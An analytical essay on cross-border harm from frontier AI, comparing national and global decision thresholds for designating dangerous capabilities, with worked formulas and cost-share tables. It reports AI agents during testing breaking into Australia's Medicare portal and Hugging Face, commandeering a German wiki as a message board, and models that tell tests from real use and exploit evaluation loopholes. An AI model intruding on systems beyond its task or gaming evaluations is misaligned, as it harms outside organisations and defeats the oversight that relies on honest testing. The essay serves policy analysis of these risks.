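# Cross-border harm from AI and the gap between national and global thresholds for dangerous capabilities

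## Capability thresholds and who sets them

Cross-border harm from AI is damage that people in one country suffer because of a model that a company in another country built or released. Whether the model is released, and with what protections, often depends on whether the developer judges beforehand that it is capable enough to count as dangerous. Developers and governments have begun to write down capability thresholds, which are defined levels of ability, for example in cyberattack or biology, at which the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The decision that a particular model has reached a threshold is called a designation.

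The models at issue are frontier models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term for general-purpose systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models in existence. Its examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, but newer models have since overtaken all three, so the term now refers to different models. Because these systems are general-purpose, nobody can sort safe models from dangerous ones by their intended use. A system that reads code well enough to find a security flaw can find it for the software's maker or for a thief.

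### Compute, capability and risk

Setting a threshold requires choosing what to measure. The easiest quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, puts general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a class that poses "systemic risk" and gives their providers heavier duties. Developers can forecast compute before training starts, but it is a poor proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

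Capability thresholds are tied more closely to the dangers people worry about. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the rough terms of OpenAI's announcement, a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new pathways without precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never plans a release.

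A risk threshold is the most direct of the three because it sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues, who collected these figures, found no frontier AI company with clear limits of this kind in 2024. They think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions mainly on them. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then to decide mainly by capability.

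OpenAI specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but leaves the people in charge to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### From a test score to a designation

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could help a malicious person do, or could do on its own, when testers try hard to bring the ability out. Under the OpenAI framework, staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using the strongest settings and best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. They still treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better technique.

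Most of these tests are automatic. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a deeper study, with expert red-teamers (people who try to misuse the model on purpose), laboratory trials or outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, then makes a judgement based on all the evidence, not only the scores.

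How much judgement this takes is plain from the biology results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The High threshold in biology is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can run that experiment to the end, so OpenAI tests whether the model can do the kind of laboratory troubleshooting that would hold a novice back. These are the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the release:

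| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in well-known lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on know-how about biological threats (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

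The thresholds are based on human experts' scores; 31%, for example, is about what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored. In the third row, Astra is either well below or well above the threshold, depending on how one counts the questions it refused to answer. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, which put Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests. It suspected that two of those three had become too easy to be informative, but still treated Astra as High as a precaution. It added that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

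OpenAI ran four harder tests of biological prediction and design for the Critical level in biology, and Astra passed none of them. The company admitted that choosing an indicative threshold was difficult for three of the four, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Probably no one can do much better at present, but this method is much less rigorous than aviation's standard of one in a billion per flight-hour.

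### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by failing to designate a dangerous model (a false negative) or by designating a harmless one (a false positive). A false negative leads to whatever damage follows, while a false positive mostly leads to lost profit and lost use. The losses from false positives are real, though easy to dismiss. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Such burdens are worth accepting when the danger is real, but they bring no benefit when the model is harmless.

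The trade-off exists only because the tests are imperfect, and in one respect they have been getting worse. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

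Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If the developer designates it as dangerous, there is a 70% chance of a false positive, and if not, there is a 30% chance of a false negative. Waiting for more evidence does not avoid the choice, because the model is either withheld or in use in the meantime. Everyone who decides therefore has a decision threshold, the probability of danger above which they designate a model, even if they have never thought about it. A higher decision threshold spares more harmless models but lets more dangerous ones through. Better tests can reduce both errors, but with the same evidence, reducing one increases the other, so where to set the decision threshold depends on how bad each error is.

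Developers have sometimes set the threshold for dangerous capabilities low. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted biological weapons. This standard requires much less evidence than showing that a model probably can provide such help. It is also easier for companies to be strict about biology, because blocking questions about pathogens likely drives away few customers. Strictness is harder in cybersecurity, since the people who want a model that finds security flaws include most of the people whose job is to fix them.

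### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI faced that harder case in the summer of 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended real systems, with no human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

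OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this standard. Without waiting to settle the question, the company moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all of Astra's agentic uses, and paused internal work that did not yet satisfy the new controls. It had reason to be nervous because in July, agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though Astra was not among them.

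The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recent ones. Astra again did far better than Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The victim only had to open a file.

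Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and it restarted its largest paused training run only on 28 August. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task midway. The public version declines requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, and OpenAI at first gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. In November OpenAI gave the same rating to a more specialised model and restricted it to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

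OpenAI could still release Astra after designating it Critical, and began the rollout two days later, on 3 September. The 2025 framework committed the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards to match, and OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. That may well be right, but the same company wrote the rule, ran the main tests, made the designation and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It can also change the rule, and Constantin reported that it was rewriting the framework by mid-August.

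### Who decides, and for whom

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and may do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Other companies have their own procedures, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

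After the developer, the home state, meaning the country where the developer is based, usually has the most say and can regulate the developer directly. OpenAI's home state is the United States, and the framework names no other government as a source of advice on which capabilities to track, though it also mentions unnamed "partners". An affected state, meaning a country harmed by a model developed elsewhere, seldom has a formal role. The European Union is a partial exception, because its AI Act covers foreign providers who sell there. The OpenAI system card records that Britain's AI Security Institute tested how easily humans could monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments that four outside organisations began inside the company in November. Under the framework, such testers can supply evidence but have no vote on the designation.

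This arrangement produces what economists call externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. If an American company wrongly clears a model and criminals use it to shut down hospitals in Kenya, most of the harm falls outside the company and the United States. Kenyan hospitals are also worse off if the company wrongly withholds a harmless model they would have used, and they have no say in either decision.

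A government's national optimum is the decision threshold that minimises the expected loss to its own country, meaning every possible loss weighted by its probability. The global optimum is the threshold that does the same for all countries together. OpenAI's definition of severe harm favours neither, since it mentions thousands of people without saying where they live. But the definition doesn't determine how heavily decision-makers will weigh a loss in another country against a delay at home. If the national and global optimum coincide, it hardly matters that a few executives and one government make the decision, so long as they are competent. If the two differ, even an honest home government with excellent tests could set the wrong threshold for the rest of the world.

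## How AI harm crosses borders and who bears it

The gap between the national and global optimum depends on how the cost of each error is divided between countries. The home share of harm, h, is the fraction of the worldwide cost of a false negative that falls on the deciding country. The home share of benefit, b, is the corresponding fraction of the cost of a false positive. A country with an h of 10% bears $1 of every $10 in damage when it wrongly clears a model. Together, h and b determine how much more lenient than the global optimum a self-interested government will be. Nobody has measured either share for AI, so any estimate for the United States, home to most of the leading developers, must rely on analogies with pandemics, computer worms and ordinary software sales.

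### Sales, crime, contagion and copies

Trade is the most ordinary way for AI harm to cross a border. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has subsidiaries and operations in Britain, the European Union, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). If a bank in Toronto relies on faulty code from a model, or a fraudster in Manchester uses one to deceive pensioners, most of the victims are near the customer. The affected state can at least regulate such sales, and its people share in the gains.

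A criminal in the home state can use a model against victims anywhere, and has a good reason to pick foreign ones, because the police who investigate are then far away. Several Russian-speaking ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, wrote their software not to run on computers set to Russian. If American criminals using an American model avoided victims at home in the same way, h would be close to zero. The same reasoning makes Americans attractive victims for a criminal in another country who has access to that model.

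An attacker who releases an engineered pathogen or a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) chooses at most the first victims. After that, the damage depends on who travels and trades with whom, who has installed security updates, and whose hospitals can cope.

Cross-border harm is harder to contain when a model's weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers produced by training a model, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. Once a developer publishes them, people can run the model on their own computers and remove its protections. The developer can't monitor what they do, cut off an abuser or recall the copies. A company that wrongly approves a hosted model can restrict it the next day and limit further damage, but neither the company nor its government can undo a mistaken release of weights.

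### The Medicare case

Harm can also cross a border before the developer releases anything. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

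The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), the agent got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and left a small test file on the server.

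The portal held only aggregate figures on health care use. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept a way to get back in. The model was unreleased and ran without the safeguards that public models usually have. Press accounts differ on whether this happened in a training exercise or an evaluation, but the effect on Australia was the same in either case.

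Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government's systems detected the intrusion for almost eight weeks. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI found it on 11 August during a review of past runs that followed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI waited another 30 days before telling anyone in Australia. In early September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles and did not mention the breach. The company later said that Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had.

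The email notice finally went out at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Canberra time, to a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly, and complained about the delay.

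OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised an Australian task force, along with credits for government work from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI had so far used the fund mainly in the United States. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him calling the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". This is not entirely reassuring, because the agent still gained access. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

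Kwon also admitted that OpenAI had found breaches of three other Australian government websites and had no settled standard for when to notify anyone. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* explains, notification was at the companies' discretion, which Australia has since proposed to change by law. OpenAI was faster to report another intrusion, into a research database at New South Wales' crime statistics office. It warned the state within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to new real-time monitoring.

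The damage was modest, but nearly all of it fell outside the home state, so h was close to zero for this incident. Australia had to investigate, set up a task force and begin moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. The United States lost almost nothing except some of OpenAI's reputation. Australians hadn't benefited from using the model either, because OpenAI hadn't released it.

That may not be the average for accidents during testing. OpenAI's agents also took over a communally edited German website to use as a message board, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), which credits Reuters with first reporting the story. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) says OpenAI kept quiet about the case for weeks. Hugging Face, however, is an American company, so much of the harm from that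 intrusion stayed in the United States. An agent searching for an answer goes wherever an answer seems likely to be. There are too few known incidents to show how often that is abroad, and some were found only because the developer went back and looked.

### How much of the harm stays in the United States

If harm from AI were spread across countries in proportion to population, the United States would bear about 4% of it, or about 26% if it were spread in proportion to economic output. These figures are sensible starting points for models with downloadable weights, which can spread anywhere. For a model from China, the home country's share would be about 17% by either measure. For one from France, it would be under 1% by population and about 3% by output.

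Covid-19 is the natural comparison for an engineered pathogen. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in 2022 that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021. About 930,000 of these, or 6%, were in the United States. The American share of officially reported Covid deaths was higher, at about 15%, largely because many poorer countries failed to record most of theirs. In China, where doctors identified the first cases, the WHO estimated around zero excess deaths over the two years, though many people died after the government dropped its strict controls in late 2022. So the first country to have an outbreak can still suffer much less than its proportional share of the deaths, at least for a while.

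The American share of the harm is much larger when deaths are valued in money. Economists usually put a price on a death by asking how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and richer people can pay more. If we weight each of the WHO's excess deaths by income per head, at roughly $70,000 for the United States, $40,000 for other rich countries, and $10,000, $2,500 and $700 for the three poorer groups of countries, the American share rises from 6% to about 36%. This weighting treats a death in Ohio as 28 times as bad as one in Kerala, which few people would accept. But a government that uses it will believe that it bears more than a third of the harm, even though about 94% of the dead are foreigners.

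Two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, offer a comparison for cyberattacks. The United States was in one sense their home state, because both spread with the help of an attack tool that its National Security Agency had built and failed to keep secret. In May, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Health Service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, while few large American organisations reported serious damage. WannaCry is therefore evidence for a low h, but h cannot be estimated from it because there is no reliable breakdown of the losses by country.

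NotPetya followed in June. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine, but the worm quickly spread to dozens of other countries. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Among American companies, Merck reported losses of about $870 million, FedEx about $400 million and Mondelez about $188 million, which together come to nearly 15% of $10 billion. Three large European victims, Saint-Gobain, Maersk and Reckitt Benckiser, lost about $810 million between them. The American companies bore 64% of the losses among these six, but that surely overstates the American share of the total damage, because large listed companies have to tell their shareholders about such losses and Ukrainian shops and ministries don't. The 15% also counts FedEx's loss as American, although it was at TNT Express, its Dutch subsidiary.

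Many attackers choose their victims, whereas the discussion so far treats victims as more or less accidental. Criminals prefer victims who can pay, and hostile governments and terrorists may single out the United States for political reasons. In recent years, security firms have found that roughly half of the victims that ransomware gangs name on their websites are American. In IBM's 2025 survey, the average cost of a data breach was $10.2 million in the United States and $4.4 million worldwide. Both measures are imperfect, since the gangs mostly name victims who refuse to pay and IBM surveys only some countries. Still, they suggest that h, measured in money, could be as high as 50% for cyberattacks on chosen targets, well above the American share of world output.

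This objection is much weaker for a pathogen. A terrorist might release one in New York, but the epidemic won't stay there. Rich countries can also buy protection. OpenAI's $1 billion defence fund is a small example, since it went first to the company's home country. Better defences lower the home country's share of the harm even when attackers would prefer to strike there.

| Route | American share, counting people | American share, counting money | Basis |
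|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold or used abroad | about 22% | perhaps half | Analogy: harm follows users and revenue |
| Misuse against chosen targets | no good figure | near zero to about half | Analogy: ransomware |
| Engineered pathogen | 4–6% | about 36% | Analogy: population and Covid-19 deaths |
| Computer worm | no good figure | roughly 15%, at most 64% | Analogy: NotPetya |
| Downloadable weights | about 4% | about 26% | Assumption: harm strikes at random |
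| Agent in the developer's own tests | near zero | near zero | Direct, but from the Medicare case alone |

### Who gains from a lenient decision

When a model is sold abroad, the share of its benefit that goes to its home country depends largely on where its customers are. In September 2025 Anthropic put the American share of Claude's consumer use at about 22%. That figure is old for such a fast-growing company, but it suggests that most of the people who would lose access to a wrongly withheld model live outside the United States.

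American customers pay more, however. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year. So did more than 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list that includes about 600 American companies. If those 600 buy Claude at the same rate as the Fortune 500, about 300 of them are large customers, which is about half of the little over 600 large customers on the whole list. This estimate measures the American share of customers rather than revenue, and it could easily be off by ten points or more. Anthropic's five biggest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so the American share of revenue also depends heavily on where those five are.

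Two other developers of AI models, Microsoft and Alphabet, also earn about half of their revenue in the United States. Most of that revenue comes from older products, so it supports the same conclusion only by analogy. Billing addresses probably overstate the American share of use somewhat, because an American software company that builds Claude into its product may sell that product to users in Brazil.

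Profit is more concentrated. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, so by withholding a model it would mostly lose expected future profit. That profit goes largely to American founders, employees and investors, and some goes to the American government in tax. But foreigners own part of the industry. The Japanese company SoftBank, for instance, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A home share of 85% for profit is a guess, but probably a reasonable one.

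The value of b also depends on how much of the loss from a false positive is lost profit and how much is lost use. With equal weights, b is about 68% if we measure use by revenue and about 54% if we measure it by users. But equal weights may overstate the share that is lost profit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that nearly all of the rest went to consumers. If AI is similar, b falls to roughly the home share of use, between 22% and 50%.

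Competition has the opposite effect. If a developer withholds a model, many customers will buy a rival's instead and lose little, so the main loss is the profit that moves to the rival. The home state hardly suffers if the rival is also American, but if the rival is foreign, the home state loses most of that profit, and b could approach or even exceed the 85% for profit alone.

The gap between h and b is therefore wide for a pandemic if we count people, with h at about 5% and b at least 20%. It is narrower if we count money, with h at about 36% and b at perhaps 50% to 70%. For ransomware and similar attacks on rich targets, the gap could disappear, since both shares may be around half. A home state that cares only about its own people has the most reason to be too lenient about biology, where most of the dead would be foreigners, and the least reason to be too lenient about cyberattacks where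 attackers prefer to target its own companies.

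## How the share of harm at home moves the threshold

A country that would suffer 5% of the damage from a dangerous model, but 60% of the loss from withholding a harmless one, has a selfish reason to be lenient. It can use a short calculation to find how lenient it should be from its own point of view. Medical researchers developed the calculation for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, and it applies to AI with few changes.

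### When to designate

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the worldwide cost of a false positive, and N the worldwide cost of a false negative. If a regulator designates the model, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If the regulator clears it, the expected cost is pN. Designating is therefore the better choice when

pN > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + N).

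The decision threshold is F/(F + N), where F is the harm from a false positive and N is the harm from a false negative. If a false negative does 99 times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents the medical version, which Pauker and Kassirer devised. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With N in place of B and F in place of H, the two formulas are identical. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. Elkan points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. A government can likewise be right to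 designate a model that is most likely harmless.

The rule is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The threshold is then F/N, or 1 to 99 in the example. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, uses a person's threshold to infer how they weigh the two kinds of error. A man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20%, but not if it were lower, must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Similarly, a regulator who won't act until a model is more likely than not to be dangerous is treating a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm, whatever the official policy is.

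N and F are harder to determine than they appear in the algebra. Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines, a mistake he finds in the costs published with a German loan dataset. A dangerous model earns money and helps its users until it causes harm, so N should be the damage minus those gains.

Analysts can also easily count the same uncertainty twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe how this happens when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment should prevent. The equivalent in AI would be to call a model dangerous only if someone will use it to cause a disaster. Then p already includes the chance that nobody tries. If "dangerous" means that the model has the ability, as it does with capability thresholds, that chance belongs in N instead. N is then an average over all models with the ability, including the many that never hurt anyone, so it may be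 much smaller than the worst case. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was, and that this could make capability thresholds too restrictive.

### Counting only the losses at home

A country that ignores everyone else bears bF when its regulator designates a harmless model and hN when its regulator clears a dangerous one. If we put these into the formula, the country should designate when

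p > bF/(bF + hN).

Expressed as odds, the threshold is (b/h) × (F/N), the global threshold multiplied by b/h. So the selfish country is too lenient if b exceeds h, too strict if h exceeds b, and right if they are equal. The country's size doesn't matter in itself. A country with 1% of the harm and 1% of the benefit would choose the global optimum even if it cared about nobody else, though with so little at stake it might not spend much on estimating p.

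Across all countries, the shares of harm add up to one, and so do the shares of benefit. If the developer's home state gets a larger share of the benefit than of the harm, the other countries together must get a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Selfish governments will therefore all want the globally optimal threshold only if the share of benefit, b, equals the share of harm, h, in every country with a stake. Otherwise, some will want a threshold above the global optimum and others one below it.

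Suppose, purely for illustration, that N is 99 and F is 1, in whatever units one likes.

| Who decides | b | h | b/h | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries together | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1% |
| The home state, counting only itself | 60% | 5% | 12 | 10.8% |
| The home state, counting foreigners at one-tenth | 64% | 14.5% | 4.4 | 4.3% |
| One country that imports the model | 1% | 3% | 0.33 | 0.34% |
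| All countries except the home state, acting as one | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 0.42% |

If the evidence indicates a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, a home state that considers only its own interests will clear it, although designating it would be better for the world. The importing country would want the model designated even at a 0.5% chance, when clearing it would be better for the world. Foreign governments that complain about American laxity therefore don't necessarily represent the world's interests either.

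These shares put the home state near the lenient end of the plausible range, because they count harm by people and benefit by money. With rough American shares for a pandemic, counting people on both sides (b = 20%, h = 5%) gives the home state a threshold of 3.9%. Counting money on both sides (b = 60%, h = 36%) gives 1.7%, which is close enough to the global threshold that an international dispute would hardly be worthwhile.

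Governments care at least a little about foreigners. Let a be the weight that a government gives to a loss abroad compared with the same loss at home, so that 0 is pure selfishness and 1 is impartiality. We replace h by h + a(1 − h), and b by b + a(1 − b). If a is 0.1, the home state's threshold falls from 10.8% to 4.3%, which removes about two-thirds of the gap. If a is 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.5%. Even a small weight lowers the threshold a lot because so much of the harm is abroad. Counting foreigners at one-tenth nearly triples the harm the home state counts, from 5% to 14.5%, but raises the benefit only from 60% to 64%.

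### From probabilities to test scores

Regulators see test scores rather than p, and a harmless model can score higher than a dangerous one. Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to analyse this kind of problem. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses, as one example, a scowl, which may mean that a person is angry or only concentrating. The observer has to choose how fierce a scowl must be before treating it as anger.

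Assume that the scores of harmless models follow a bell curve, and that those of dangerous models follow another of the same width, but higher up. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), and it measures how well the test tells the two kinds of model apart. The best cut-off, according to Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, lies at

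[ln((1 − q)/q) + ln(F/N)] / d′

standard deviations from the midpoint between the peaks, where q is the share of all models that are dangerous and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula raises the cut-off when dangerous models are rare and lowers it when missing one is costly. A selfish country puts bF and hN in place of F and N, so its cut-off moves up by ln(b/h)/d′.

With a b/h of 12 and a d′ of 2, the shift is 1.24 standard deviations. If 10% of models are dangerous, the best cut-off for the world is 1.20 below the midpoint, while the home state's is just above it. For 1,000 models, again with N at 99 and F at 1, this has the following results:

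| Illustrative result | Global cut-off | Home state's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed (of 100) | 1.4 | 17 |
| Harmless models designated (of 900) | 521 (58%) | 134 (15%) |
| Expected cost per model, whole world | 0.66 | 1.81 |
| Part of that cost borne by the home state | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Part borne by all other countries | 0.34 | 1.65 |

Using its own cut-off halves the home state's costs but raises the rest of the world's costs nearly fivefold. Other countries lose more than eight dollars for every dollar the home state saves.

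In this example, the globally optimal regulator designates more than half of all harmless models and is right about only 48% of models overall. The home state's regulator is right about 85%, but it lets through 12 times as many dangerous models. Anyone who judged the two by accuracy would prefer the lenient one, and companies and newspapers may well think the strict one incompetent. Maniscalco and colleagues caution against calling a strategy optimal without naming the measure it is optimal for.

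Better tests help even if governments remain just as selfish. The home state's cut-off adds 2.7 per model to the world's losses when d′ is 1, 1.15 when d′ is 2 and 0.43 when d′ is 3. Models that recognise when they are being tested lower d′, which makes the tests less accurate and worsens the conflict between countries. The exact figures depend on the two bell curves, a convenient assumption that can't yet be checked because nobody has scores from a hundred models known to be dangerous.

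### When the gap matters

The b/h ratio always multiplies the threshold odds by the same number, but this doesn't always change the decision. Keep the home state's b/h at 12 and vary the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a false negative (F = 1) | Global optimum | Home state's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92% |
| 9 | 10% | 57% |
| 99 | 1% | 10.8% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.0012% |

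In the bottom row, a government that doesn't care at all about foreigners should still act on a chance of about one in 80,000, because its own 5% share of the harm would be enormous. Someone who thinks advanced AI has even a 1% chance of killing most of humanity therefore doesn't need to appeal to concern for foreigners. Clearing such a model would already be against the home government's own interests. If the government cleared it anyway, the likelier explanations would be that it doesn't believe the 1% estimate or that its decision-makers don't represent its citizens.

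The split between countries changes the decision only if the regulator's estimate falls between the two thresholds. Suppose the loss from a miss is 9,999 times the loss from a false alarm. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 5% will designate the model under either rule, and one who puts it at 0.001% will clear it under either rule. A sceptic who puts it at 0.05% will designate the model if they count the whole world's losses and clear it if they count only their own country's. For moderate harms, the gap between the thresholds covers estimates that ordinary regulators make. If the loss from a miss is only nine times the loss from a false alarm, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous should clearly be designated when global losses count, but clearly be cleared when only the home state's do.

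This weakens the argument that national selfishness is the main problem. The ratio of b to h is probably widest for engineered pandemics, but N is so large there that the ratio may not matter. The ratio matters most for moderate harms, but b and h may be about equal for ransomware, one of the best-known of these. The argument still applies to moderate harms that mostly happen abroad, such as fraud aimed at foreigners or agents that break into other countries' websites, and to larger dangers when the regulator is sceptical of them.

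A large N also has no effect if h is zero. Elkan notes that when a wrong answer is no worse for the decision-maker than the right one, the best policy is to give the same answer every time. A government whose people would bear none of the damage would clear every model, including one it knew to be dangerous. The opposite can happen in a country whose companies would gain the customers of a withheld foreign model. Its b is negative, so if it bears any harm, it would want every such model withheld, even the harmless ones.

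All of this assumes that the regulator's probabilities are sound. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), which uses the same formula for automated decisions, warns that fixed thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, events rated 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but AI regulators have almost no disasters to check theirs against. A regulator who estimates 1% when the true probability is about 11% will apply the globally optimal rule and still make the same mistake as a state that counts only harm at home.

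Real decision-makers may not follow the formula either. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds doctors use in practice often differ from the calculated ones, and that researchers have tried to explain the difference by regret, among other factors. An official who expects to lose their job over a missed attack may be much stricter than b and h would predict. The formula shows whether a country's interests favor a higher or lower threshold, but it does not predict what its officials will do.

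### May a government favour its own people?

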